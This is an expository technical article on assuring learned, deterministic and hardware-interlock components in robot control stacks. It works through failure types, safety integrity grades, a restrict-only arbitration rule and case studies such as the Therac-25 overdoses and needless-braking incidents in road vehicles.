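# Assurance of learned, deterministic and hardware-interlock sources in robot control

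## Sources in a robot's control stream and the ways they fail

A single program rarely controls a mobile warehouse robot. A trained neural network may choose the route while a short piece of fixed code caps the speed, and a switch in the bumper may cut the motors regardless of what either program has computed. Engineers who argue that such a robot is safe must decide how far the argument can rely on each component. They need assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a component does what the safety argument requires.

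The control stream is the time-ordered flow of commands, perception reports, limits and stop signals that decides what the robot's actuators (chiefly its motors and brakes) do. A source is any component that adds to that stream. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which the stream runs. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, models select actions from those measurements, controllers turn the actions into motor commands, and the resulting motion changes what the sensors measure next. Parts of the loop run at different speeds, so the stream at any moment holds messages of different ages. A route may stay good for several seconds, while a braking decision is out of date after a tenth of a second.

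### One robot, four sources

For example, a low wheeled platform might carry shelves of goods past human pickers at up to 2 metres per second. Its camera feeds a person detector, a neural network trained on labelled images to report where people are. A second network, the planner, proposes a path and a speed. Both networks are learned sources, which means their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a list of rules that someone can read.

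The robot also has a laser scanner, which measures the distance to surrounding objects. A small program compares each distance with a protective field, an area of floor ahead of the robot, and commands a stop if anything lies inside. That program is a deterministic source, meaning software with fixed, inspectable rules that gives the same output for the same input. The robot's contact bumper is wired to a relay, an electrically operated switch in the drive motors' power line. Pressing the bumper opens the relay and cuts power to the motors. The bumper is a hardware interlock, a physical or hard-wired device that stops a motion without relying on the control software.

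Commercial robots have a similar structure. MiR's *Safety functions overview*, from a mobile robot's manual, lists laser scanners that monitor a protective field whose shape depends on speed. The robot starts moving again automatically two seconds after the field clears. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describes a similar design for Amazon Robotics. A laser scanner and a depth camera feed a neural network, which is followed by a path planner and a motion controller. The local safety logic has only two states, normal and emergency stop.

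The four sources will sometimes conflict, and the arbiter determines which one prevails. For example, the planner may command 1.8 metres per second along a clear aisle while the detector reports a picker standing 1.5 metres off to one side. Negri's design allows at most 1.0 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. The protective field is empty, so the scanner's program imposes no limit. A simple arbiter selects the lowest speed, and the robot slows to 1.0 metre per second. If the picker then steps into the field, the stop command overrides everything else. Under this rule, an error in one source can slow the robot unnecessarily, but it can never make the robot go faster than the other sources permit.

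Recent research systems build versions of this rule into their architecture. In *CRAFT* (2026), a control framework for robots run by learned planners, the planners may propose actions but cannot send physical commands. A separate supervisor sends them, and "a learned proposal cannot relax an authoritative constraint". *DynaHarness* (2026) puts learned and hand-written skills through one command interface, where both are subject to the same preconditions and a safety check that runs 50 times a second.

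The bumper's relay sits in the power line, downstream of the arbiter, and no message can close it while something presses the bumper. A stop sent as a message can be lost. In one of Negri's hazard scenarios, radio interference blocks an emergency-stop command and the robot, which never confirms receipt, keeps driving. As a related precaution, the supervisor in *CRAFT* does not accept an acknowledged cancellation as proof that the robot has stopped.

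### How the sources fail

Safety engineers sort failures by cause, because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

A random hardware failure is a breakdown caused by wear or chance, and engineers can estimate how often it will happen. For example, after years of switching, the contacts of the bumper's relay may weld together, so the motors keep running after the next collision. Nobody can predict which relay will fail or when, but tests on large batches show roughly how many will. Adding a second relay in series works well because two relays are unlikely to weld in the same week.

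A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design, code or training that recurs whenever its conditions recur. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), repeats the definition of the resulting failure from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes it. In the example robot, suppose an engineer sizes the protective field for an empty platform. Travelling at 2 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the empty robot stops in 1.0 metre, within its 1.2-metre field. A full load reduces the braking to 1.25 metres per second squared and increases the stopping distance to 1.6 metres. Every fully loaded robot in the fleet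 would then overrun its field by 40 centimetres on every full-speed stop, even with a second scanner that had the same settings.

A robot can be dangerous even when nothing is broken or badly built. Low sun through an open loading door can wash out the camera image, so that the detector reports an empty aisle when a person is in it. This is a performance insufficiency, a harmful limit of a component that is working as built. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind in cars and leaves faults to a separate standard, ISO 26262. Laser scanners have such limits too. In another of Negri's scenarios, a passing robot blocks the scanner's view for 67 milliseconds and a person walks into the gap. A robot at full speed travels 13 centimetres in that time.

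The last two types can overlap. Negri also considers workers in yellow vests, which the training images did not include, and classes the case as a mismatch with "no component failure". It could equally be classed as a systematic fault in the choice of training data, depending on whether anybody had specified that the detector must recognise yellow vests. Either way, the detector misses these workers on every shift until someone retrains it.

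In a common-cause failure, several sources fail from one shared cause. If the person detector and the protective-field program run on the same computer, a dip in its power supply stops both, and a safety argument that counted them as two protections loses both. The bumper still works because its relay does not use that computer. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of robots that plan with learned simulations of their surroundings, warns that monitors and planners may share sensors, internal state, clocks or authority and so fail together. The shared cause can be of any type, such as a worn capacitor, a software bug, or steam that obscures both the camera's and the scanner's view.

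Before safety functions moved into software, functional safety (the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly) dealt mostly with random hardware failures. According to ISO/IEC, software shifted the focus to systematic failures. Learned sources shift it further. Although the sensor that feeds a trained network may wear out, the network itself does not, so nearly everything that can go wrong inside it is a systematic fault or a performance insufficiency.

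### Safety functions and their grades

A safety function protects against one specific hazardous event by bringing the system to a safe state or keeping it there. "Stop before hitting a person in the robot's path" is a safety function, but "drive carefully" is too vague to be one. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers to the machinery standard ISO 13849, lists what designers must write down for each function. The list includes the triggering event, the reaction, the permitted response time, the conditions for restarting and the function's priority over others that might require a different action at the same time.

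Designers must also state how dependable the function has to be. IEC 61508 grades this in Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and ISO 13849 in Performance Levels (PL) from a to e. For functions in frequent or continuous use, each grade on both scales corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the robot without the protection, whether or not anyone is hurt. PL d and SIL 2 both cover the range from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, so one component can carry both grades. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* describes an ultrasonic person sensor rated SIL 2 and PL d, with a stated probability of dangerous failure below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

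MiR gives a failure rate of 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for its scanner-based personnel detection. One robot running day and night would lose that protection about once in 155 years on average. In a fleet of a thousand, this would happen about six times a year.

A grade requires a low enough failure rate, but the rate alone does not determine the grade. MiR's overspeed stop and speed monitor have the same rate, 2.82 × 10⁻⁷, yet the manual grades the first PL c and the second PL d. Its emergency stop, at 5.54 × 10⁻⁸, falls in the range for PL e but is graded PL d. Under ISO 13849, the grade also depends on the architecture, how many of its own faults the system detects, and the measures against common-cause and systematic failures. According to Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022), the standard for industrial robots then in force required both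 PL d and a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function.

Those hourly rates are estimates of hardware failure and exclude failures like the short protective field and the dazzled camera. This makes it hard to place a learned detector on the scale. Negri's framework requires perception to catch at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios. If the robot meets one person an hour on a collision course, a miss lasts for the whole encounter, and no other source intervenes, missing 2% means 0.02 dangerous failures per hour, which is 20,000 times the upper limit of PL d.

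Glare lasts much longer than three frames, so a detector that misses a person because of glare is likely to miss them again in the next few frames. If misses were independent, a detector that overlooks a person in one frame out of 50 would overlook the same person in three consecutive frames only once in 125,000 tries. Lighting can also change slowly. In Negri's lighting scenario, a gradual change in the colour of the warehouse lamps lowers the detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, with no alarm.

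### Three postures

A safety argument can treat a source in one of three ways, called assurance postures. The postures differ in safety credit, which is how much risk reduction the argument may attribute to the source.

| Posture | What the argument claims | On what evidence | Against which failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassured supplemental | No safety credit, though the source may help | Evidence that the source cannot weaken the other protections | None that the argument counts |
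| Independently assured | A stated risk reduction, such as PL d | Evidence that still holds if the source it checks or backs up is wrong | Faults and insufficiencies of that other source |
| Diversely assured | The same, and that one mistake is unlikely to defeat both sources | The same, plus a real difference in principle, design or evidence | Those, and many common-cause failures |

In the example robot, the person detector can be an unassured supplement as long as it can only lower the speed. The protective-field program is independently assured if its evidence (scanner failure rates, braking tests, reviewed code) makes no reference to the detector or the planner. For runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) states that this independence lets engineers retrain or replace the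 learned part "without touching the safety case". The bumper is diverse from the scanner because it senses by touch, so a badly drawn field or a blinded laser does not affect it. But it acts only after contact, which limits the harm it can prevent at 2 metres per second.

The three names are descriptive labels, and searches up to December 2026 found no standard or paper that uses them. The practice behind them is documented, however. *The SIS, of which the SIF is part, is adequately safe*, part of a worked safety case for a propeller-driven robot in radiological work, states that "no claim is made for the Image Classifier". The argument relies instead on a collision sensor, which the case describes as diverse from the classifier and independent of it. *Assumptions*, another page of the same case, explains that its writers could not justify the classifier's safety.

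The closest published scheme is the usage levels in TR 5469. They run from A1, for AI that can make decisions inside a safety-related system, to D, for AI separated from the safety function so that it cannot affect it. Level C, for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, includes techniques that give extra risk reduction and "whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk". Such techniques are close to unassured supplements. The levels grade only uses of AI, so they do not cover the relation between a scanner and a bumper.

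Classification takes judgement even within the scheme. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) assigns level D to a learned forecast that warns ship-fuelling crews of hydrogen build-up, because a conventional emergency shutdown works without it. Level C looks like the better fit, because the forecast is meant to let operators act before the shutdown has to trigger, and TR 5469's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act.

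Disputes like this arise because a posture is a property of the safety argument, not the device. In June 2026, NVIDIA described a warehouse system that uses learned perception and cameras on the building to track people around a loading bay. When a driverless forklift is inside a trailer and the cameras show nobody in the bay, the system temporarily mutes the forklift's own safety sensors so that the trailer walls do not keep stopping it. If the cameras could only slow the forklift down, its onboard protection would still work when they missed a person. Because they can mute that protection, a missed person may encounter a forklift with its safety sensors off, and the safety argument has to show that this is rare enough. NVIDIA's design includes a monitor that restores the onboard protection when a camera is blocked or the lighting drifts away from the training conditions.

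## Why the kind of source does not decide how far it can be trusted

A safety argument needs a source to do a particular job under particular conditions, and fixed code and relays can fail at their jobs. The common shortcut of treating a robot's learned sources as untrustworthy, its fixed code as trustworthy and its hardware as safe is therefore unreliable. The shortcut has some basis, since nobody can read a trained network the way an engineer reads a page of rules, a deterministic program gives the same output for the same input, and a relay has no code to contain a bug.

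### Fixed rules can repeat a mistake

A deterministic program is easier to test because an engineer needs to check each input only once. But if its output for an input is wrong, it will be wrong every time that input recurs, as with the protective field sized for an empty platform.

A program can also process its input correctly when that input leaves out the danger. Most safety laser scanners measure distances in a single flat plane. In Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, Knut Sandven, the sensor maker's chief executive, describes a worker crouching beside a moving robot. A scan plane at leg height misses the worker's head and torso, which are now low and in the robot's path. Sandven sells an alternative to these scanners, but simple geometry supports his example. Suppose the worker's head is just above the scan plane and half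 a metre closer to the robot than the worker's feet. The empty warehouse robot, travelling at 2 metres per second, starts braking when the feet reach the edge of its 1.2-metre field. The head is then 0.7 metres away, but the robot needs a metre to stop, so it hits the head at √(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.7), or about 1.1 metres per second.

Sandven argues that a source can be trusted because it is deterministic. Sound travels at a known speed, and an echo either returns within a set time or does not, so engineers can calculate a worst-case response time. This is an advantage, but engineers still have to test which surfaces return an echo.

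A distance reading also does not include its age. If new scans stop arriving and the last one stays in memory, the program still compares the field correctly, but with a stretch of floor that the robot passed a second ago, 2 metres back. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a control architecture for industrial robots, deals with this by adding a timestamp, a sequence number and a checksum to every message between the parts of the robot's computer. If a message is briefly late, the robot enters a restricted mode, and if the lateness persists, it stops.

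The same work measured timing errors in a fixed control program meant to run once every millisecond. While the program shared a processor with perception software, 2.04% of its cycles were off by more than 50 microseconds, and the worst was off by 321.5. Once it had its own processor cores and memory, the worst error was 32.8 microseconds. At 2 metres per second, 321.5 microseconds is 0.6 millimetres of travel, which matters more to an arm's joint control than to a stopping distance. Yen and colleagues have not yet tested whether the checks catch deliberately corrupted messages.

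### The Therac-25

The best-known accidents caused by trust in fixed code involved the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). AECL installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

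Leveson explains the hazard in *Medical Devices*. In electron mode, the machine treated shallow tissue with a weak beam that magnets spread over the treatment area. X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because a metal cone called the flattener absorbed most of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it reached the patient without passing through the flattener.

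The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 kept their hardware interlocks and could run without a computer, which only added convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL replaced many interlocks with software checks. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and noted that software does not wear out. The analysts put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no justification.

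In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for electrons. She quickly corrected this common slip, and the screen showed that the beam was ready. According to Leveson and Turner, one software routine had already read the "x", set the beam for X-rays and begun adjusting the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds. It did not read the entry again. A second routine did read the correction and moved the turntable to its electron position. No part of the software compared the two settings.

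The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The operator, used to harmless pauses, pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose as he got up to find help. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within the month.

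AECL's engineers could not at first reproduce the fault. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, reproduced it with the operator and found that it appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, which Hager had to practice. The software was deterministic, but its input included the timing of the keystrokes, so testers who typed slowly never triggered the fault. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university page that reproduces Leveson's list of causes, the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone.

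The Therac-20 had the same software fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on the centre's Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, then stopped tripping for months. After the Tyler accidents, Borger traced the trips to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions, which triggered the bug. It was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

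The interlocks had therefore protected patients and hidden the fault. Years of safe treatment on the Therac-20 were evidence about the software and the circuits together, and AECL reused some of the software without the circuits. Its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. The same mistake is easy to make with a robot. If a learned planner drives for a year behind a protective field without hitting anyone, the record shows only that the two are safe together. The number of times the field had to stop the robot is better evidence about the planner than the absence of collisions.

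Correcting the bug would not have been enough, because in January 1987 a different software defect led to a patient's overdose in Yakima, Washington. According to Leveson and Turner, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. AECL then added an independent sensor of the turntable's position and a hardware circuit that cuts off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too high.

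The Therac-25 is unusual in that its faults were coding errors. Leveson (2017) writes in the retrospective *The Therac-25* that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements. Yet most standards for safety-critical software concentrate on whether the code meets its requirements. A review of that kind might have found the Tyler bug, but it would pass the program with the short protective field.

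### How a relay chain removes power

The Therac-20's circuits worked because the beam could not start without them. The warehouse robot's bumper has the same relation to its motors. A typical chain works as follows:

1. A low-voltage supply sends a small current through the bumper switch, then through the emergency-stop button, then through the coil of the relay. Both switches stay closed until someone presses them.
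2. The current makes the coil a magnet, which holds the relay's contacts together against a spring. The contacts are in the power line to the drive motors, so the motors have power only while the coil has current.
3. A collision opens the bumper switch. The current stops, the magnet lets go, and the spring pushes the contacts apart.
4. The motors lose power. In many designs the wheel brakes also need current to stay open, so springs clamp them shut at the same moment.

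This chain tolerates any software error because software can only control how the motors use the energy that reaches them, and none reaches them when the contacts are open. The designer therefore does not need to list everything that could go wrong in the code, such as a crashed planner, a corrupt message or a controller rewritten by an intruder. The chain also tends to fail safely, since a broken wire or a dead supply stops the current just as the bumper does. The main exception is a welded contact.

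All this depends on keeping software out of the coil's circuit. Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. *Jiao* is an intermediate case, in which a separate safety program controls the motor-enable lines, the brake relays and the emergency-stop circuits, and can override any motion command. The program keeps working if the planner crashes, but it runs on a reserved part of the planner's processor, so a fault in the chip, or in the software that divides it, could disable both.

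### What an interlock cannot sense or prevent

An interlock responds only to the condition that its sensor detects. *Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems* (Sudhakar, 2026), by an independent researcher, illustrates this limit with an unbuilt design in which a learned vision system feeds a circuit that can trigger only a fixed set of hard-wired actions. No error in the vision system can produce an action outside that set, but if the system misidentifies what it sees, the circuit triggers the action suited to the mistaken identification.

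Hardware sensors can also give wrong readings. The Therac-25 measured each dose with ion chambers, but the concentrated beam saturated them, so they indicated a low dose during the overdose. This was a performance insufficiency, and it recurred under the same conditions as reliably as a software bug.

People can also defeat interlocks, and frequent, usually pointless stops give them a motive. The Therac-25's pauses came from its software, but they show how operators get used to overriding stops. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators could resume treatment with one key up to five times before the machine required a full reset. The Tyler operator testified that her training led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. In a warehouse, the equivalent would be a bumper that trips on every door sill until someone joins its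 two wires together. The relay coil then always has current and the relay passes any test done on it alone, but the safety argument still includes a protection that no longer exists. Leveson describes reviewing modern safety-critical systems in which operators can switch off alarms and the next operator has no indication that they are off.

Removing power is safe only if the robot is safe without it. A wheeled platform stands still with its brakes on, but a humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. If its motors lose power, it will probably fall, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Even a controlled stop can be the wrong choice. Most humanoids respond to a stop command by setting their target speed to zero and leaving the walking controller to slow them down, which fails if the robot is running or turning sharply. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) argue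 in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* that forcing an upright stop can then do more harm than a controlled fall.

Their alternative is a learned source. They trained one network to bring a Unitree G1 humanoid to a standstill, and two more to estimate whether a stop is still possible. One estimates the probability of success from the outcomes of earlier stops. The other uses physical signals such as the body's height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable for several control steps in a row. Otherwise it sets its joints to resist movement and lowers itself to the ground.

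In simulation, Long and colleagues started the robot from 179,650 poses and speeds taken from recordings of human movement that were not used to train the networks. The stopping network succeeded in 96.4% of these cases. At speeds below 2 metres per second it succeeded more than 94% of the time, and the limit of recovery was around 2 to 3 metres per second. The two estimators together wrongly approved 3.89% of the cases in which a stop was not possible. In a further 590 simulated trials, 9 of 510 stops failed among the movements that the physical estimate rated easiest, and all 30 failed among those it rated hardest.

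The learned source can stop a humanoid upright, which the relay cannot, but it still falls far short of the usual safety grades. A robot that received one stop command a day from states like these would fail to stop upright about 0.0015 times per hour. If every such failure counted as dangerous, that rate would be about 1,500 times the upper limit of PL d. The simulated states are probably harder than those in an ordinary working day, so the actual rate would be lower, but nobody has shown by how much.

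An arm that is holding something has a similar problem. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. In its simulations, a policy began a forbidden task, and then a version retrained not to do the task took over. Some retrained versions finished the task anyway, and others left it unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding. In one set of tests, three retraining methods prevented the forbidden result in every run, yet between 22.5% and 40% of the runs included a physical incident such as a dropped object.

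Liu and colleagues then trained a policy to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. On ordinary tasks it completed the forbidden action in 1.3% of runs, with no recorded incidents. They used only tasks where holding still was acceptable, so the result does not cover a robot holding, for example, a pan over a lit stove. A relay that cut power to the gripper could also make it drop the bottle, unless the gripper locked mechanically.

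### A learned policy behind a command interlock

A designer who distrusts a learned policy might put a simple interlock in front of it that lets the robot move only when it has received a command. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how much protection this gives. They ran six trained policies from five model families in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. They changed only the instruction between conditions, keeping the same 200 starting arrangements and random seeds.

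With the correct instructions, the six policies completed the right task in 75.5% to 96.0% of episodes. With an empty instruction, all six still moved the robot in all 200 episodes, and five of them completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task, but it touched the stove first in 198 of the 200 episodes.

Jang and colleagues then used the recorded episodes to calculate what a command-presence interlock would have changed, without using a physical device. They replaced each episode that had an empty instruction with one in which the arm stayed still, and left the others unchanged. The table gives the number of episodes, out of 200, in which the policy completed a task that nobody had specified.

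| Policy | Empty instruction (interlock blocks) | "do something" (interlock passes) | "xxx" (interlock passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 188 | 180 | 173 |
| GR00T N1.7, retrained for the study | 126 | 121 | 126 |
| Evo-1 | 113 | 136 | 129 |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 87 | 103 | 99 |
| Fast-WAM | 61 | 75 | 68 |
| SmolVLA | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The interlock removes every completion in the first column, as intended. The next two columns are almost as bad as the first, because the interlock cannot distinguish a meaningless string from a real command. Impossible instructions pass too. When told to "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", the two GR00T policies never held still in 400 episodes and completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0% of them. Instructions for a different task in the same kitchen also pass, and the two policies carried them out in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes.

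The interlock does not check whether anyone meant the command, whether the robot can carry it out, or whether it is a good idea at that moment. It checks only once, when the command arrives. The policy then acts for the rest of the episode, and nothing tests whether the motion still matches the request. This may be enough if a person types and confirms every command, but if the commands come from speech recognition or another model, the robot is only as safe as that source.

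Jang and colleagues also tried to make the policies themselves hold still. Adding a sentence that told them not to move without a task stopped none of the six. A fixed rule that compared the policy's first planned motion with its motion for an empty instruction worked for five policies, but with π0.5 it kept the robot from acting on 22% of genuine instructions and let 34% of the "xxx" episodes through. Retraining on examples of holding still prevented nearly all contact, but how often the arm stayed in place depended on the random seed used in training. With one seed it stayed in place in at least 87.5% of episodes on every non-task input, and with another the figure was between 1% and 57%.

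The study used only one kitchen layout and no real robot. None of its tasks was hazardous, so it measured unrequested action, not harm. Jang and colleagues would like the policy itself to generate an explicit decision about whether to start. That would make errors easier to trace, but the decision would still come from a learned source and need its own evidence.

### What the kind of source does indicate

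The kind of source still matters, because it determines which faults engineers look for and what evidence is possible. With relays and switches, the main concern is random hardware failure. These parts have few ways to fail, and engineers can measure their failure rates, inspect the wiring, and press the robot's bumper once a week to see whether the motors stop. These checks don't show whether the bumper is in the right place.

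A deterministic source fails through systematic faults, or in situations that it was never designed to handle. Engineers can read the program, replay an input exactly, and sometimes prove that the program meets its specification. Hours of trouble-free running are weaker evidence than they appear. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the Therac-25's software for 2,700 hours, but explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. For 2,700 hours, that bound is roughly one failure in 900 hours, more than a thousand times the upper limit of PL d. The calculation also assumes that future use resembles past use, but the Tyler operator had become faster at typing with practice.

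A learned source can be expected to fail mostly in situations unlike its training data, and the evidence about it is statistical and applies only to one trained version. Training with different random seeds gives different results, so an engineer cannot carry test results over from one version to the next.

Two sources of different kinds can also fail together. If the same wrong braking figure sets both the size of the scanner's field and the depth of the bumper's padding, the robot will overrun both.

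## Unassured supplemental sources: useful, but given no safety credit

The safety argument for an unassured supplemental source claims only that the robot is no more dangerous with it than without it, so nobody has to prove that the source works. Nuclear engineers also use the term "credit". In *Worked Example 4* from EPRI, a US power industry research institute, the safety analysis credits a second air-conditioning train with providing what a safe shutdown needs if the first train fails during an accident. A spare fan that the analysis did not count would have no credit, even after 30 years without a fault.

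### The deletion test and the worst-output test

An unassured source qualifies as supplemental only if the safety argument passes two tests. In the deletion test, engineers remove the source from the design and check that every claim still holds. In the worst-output test, they leave the source connected, assume it sends the most harmful output at the worst moment, and check the claims again.

The worst-output test is harder to pass than the deletion test. A safety argument that holds for every possible output also holds when the source sends nothing, but an argument that holds without the source can fail when the source is wrong. Suppose the warehouse robot may speed up from 2 to 2.5 metres per second whenever the person detector reports an empty aisle. Without the detector, the robot still stops inside its 1.2-metre protective field, so the design passes the deletion test. If the detector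 wrongly reports an empty aisle and the robot speeds up, it needs 1.56 metres to stop and hits a person standing at the edge of the field at about 1.2 metres per second.

NVIDIA's loading-bay cameras also fail the worst-output test. A false report that the bay is empty can mute the forklift's own sensors, so the cameras cannot be used as unassured supplements.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to examine this kind of problem in reactor control systems. It identified that overfilling a steam generator or reactor vessel, or cooling the vessel too far, could be more severe than earlier analyses had assumed. Its review also covered the December 1985 event at Rancho Seco, when the plant's integrated control system lost power.

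A source can also do harm without sending a wrong message. Yen and colleagues found that perception software disturbed the timing of a control program on the same processor, so the worst case for a learned detector includes using up processor time that the stop function needs. The test has to cover everything the source shares with the credited protections, including memory, network and power supply.

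In their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call a reason why a claim might not be supported a "defeater". For an unassured source, the claim is that the source cannot weaken the other protections. Each harmful output is a possible defeater of that claim, and engineers must rule it out.

### The restrict-only rule

The usual rule, which follows from the worst-output test, is that such a source may remove motions from the set the credited sources permit but may not add any. Let P be that permitted set at a given moment, and suppose the evidence shows that every motion in P is safe. The supplemental source proposes its own set of acceptable motions, U. If the robot performs only motions in both sets, it stays inside P whatever U contains. If the source can add even one motion outside P, that motion could be dangerous, and no evidence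 rules this out.

The source may therefore remove options but never add them. The arbiter that selects the lowest speed follows this rule. The source may slow or stop the robot, but it may not clear a stop, raise a speed limit or shrink a protective field. Even a settings change that shrinks the field can cause a collision. If the field shrinks to 0.6 metres, a robot moving at 2 metres per second will still be moving at 1.3 metres per second when it hits an obstacle detected at the field's edge.

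Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026) state the rule in *RegenHarness*, a control framework they tried on a four-legged robot: "A safety veto is monotonic: later components cannot relax it." A supplemental source can still withdraw its own restriction, because the robot then returns to what the credited sources allow.

The derivation assumes that slowing and stopping are always in P and that a motion that is safe once is safe however often the robot performs it, but neither assumption always holds.

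### When a stop does the harm

If the detector falsely stops the robot on a ramp, the laser scanner could have commanded the same stop, so the safety argument must already cover halting a loaded robot there without it rolling away or tipping its shelves. But the detector can make these stops more frequent. If one ramp stop in a million ends with the load sliding off, and the scanner stops the robot on the ramp once every ten hours, loads slide off at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the detector adds 20 false stops an hour there, the rate rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 20 times the upper limit of PL d.

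A counter in the arbiter can limit how often the detector stops the robot. After a set number of these stops in an hour, the arbiter ignores the detector and alerts a technician. Disconnecting the detector is always an option because the robot is safe without it. The counter needs assurance evidence, but it is a few lines of fixed code.

A slowdown can also cause a collision from behind. Suppose a worker drives a pallet truck 2 metres behind the robot, both at 2 metres per second, and takes 1.5 seconds to react. The robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared and stops in 1 metre. The truck travels 3 metres before the worker starts to brake, so it hits the robot at full speed. If the robot had slowed at 0.5 metres per second squared, the worker could have braked at 2 metres per second squared and stayed more than a metre behind it. The arbiter should therefore limit how abruptly the detector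 may slow the robot, but still let the scanner command full braking.

Road vehicles provide documented cases of harm from needless braking. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that hard braking by Zoox's self-driving software contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. According to Zoox, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside the car in one case and wrongly anticipated a collision in another, and a motorcycle hit the car from behind each time. Zoox's preliminary view was that neither problem was a safety defect, because such situations were rare and the harm slight, but the company recalled the software. Needless braking by a supplemental source would have the same effect, although Zoox's software was itself driving the car.

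Automatic emergency braking is closer to a supplement, because a human is driving. NHTSA received 1,294 complaints of unwanted braking in Honda cars and counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. These counts come from complaints, so they do not give a rate per kilometre, and they leave out the collisions that the system prevented. In July 2026, Honda's *Product Update* (2026) announced new software for the system on some of these cars.

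Unexpected slowing is not always dangerous. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed an inquiry into nearly 695,000 Teslas after finding that the slowdowns generally posed no significant risk of a rear-end collision. Complaints had fallen from about 300 when the inquiry opened in 2022 to 19 in 2025. But TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two deadly cases in which the cars had stopped on freeways before the impact.

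### When false stops lead people to remove protection

A detector that is right about almost every image can still cause frequent false stops. If it examines ten images a second and wrongly reports a person in one image out of 10,000, it stops the robot needlessly 3.6 times an hour, or about 29 times in an eight-hour shift, and staff will want to switch it off.

Infostart's *Fantomfékezés, avagy amikor túl jó egy autó biztonsági rendszere* (2026) reports that a Dutch association of professional drivers recommends temporarily switching off assistance systems in crowded or chaotic traffic. The association argues that they often brake at full force where an experienced driver would slow gently.

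Switching off an unassured source does not weaken the safety argument, since the robot has to be safe without it. The danger is that staff also switch off something the argument relies on. This is likely if one switch or reset button serves both the detector and the scanner, or if staff can't tell which of them caused a stop. Separate controls and indicator lights address this problem, but they don't stop staff from getting used to overriding every stop.

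Designers can make the same trade-off in software. In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's software suppressed its own braking for one second whenever it detected an emergency. The company had added this "action suppression" because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the human operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her.

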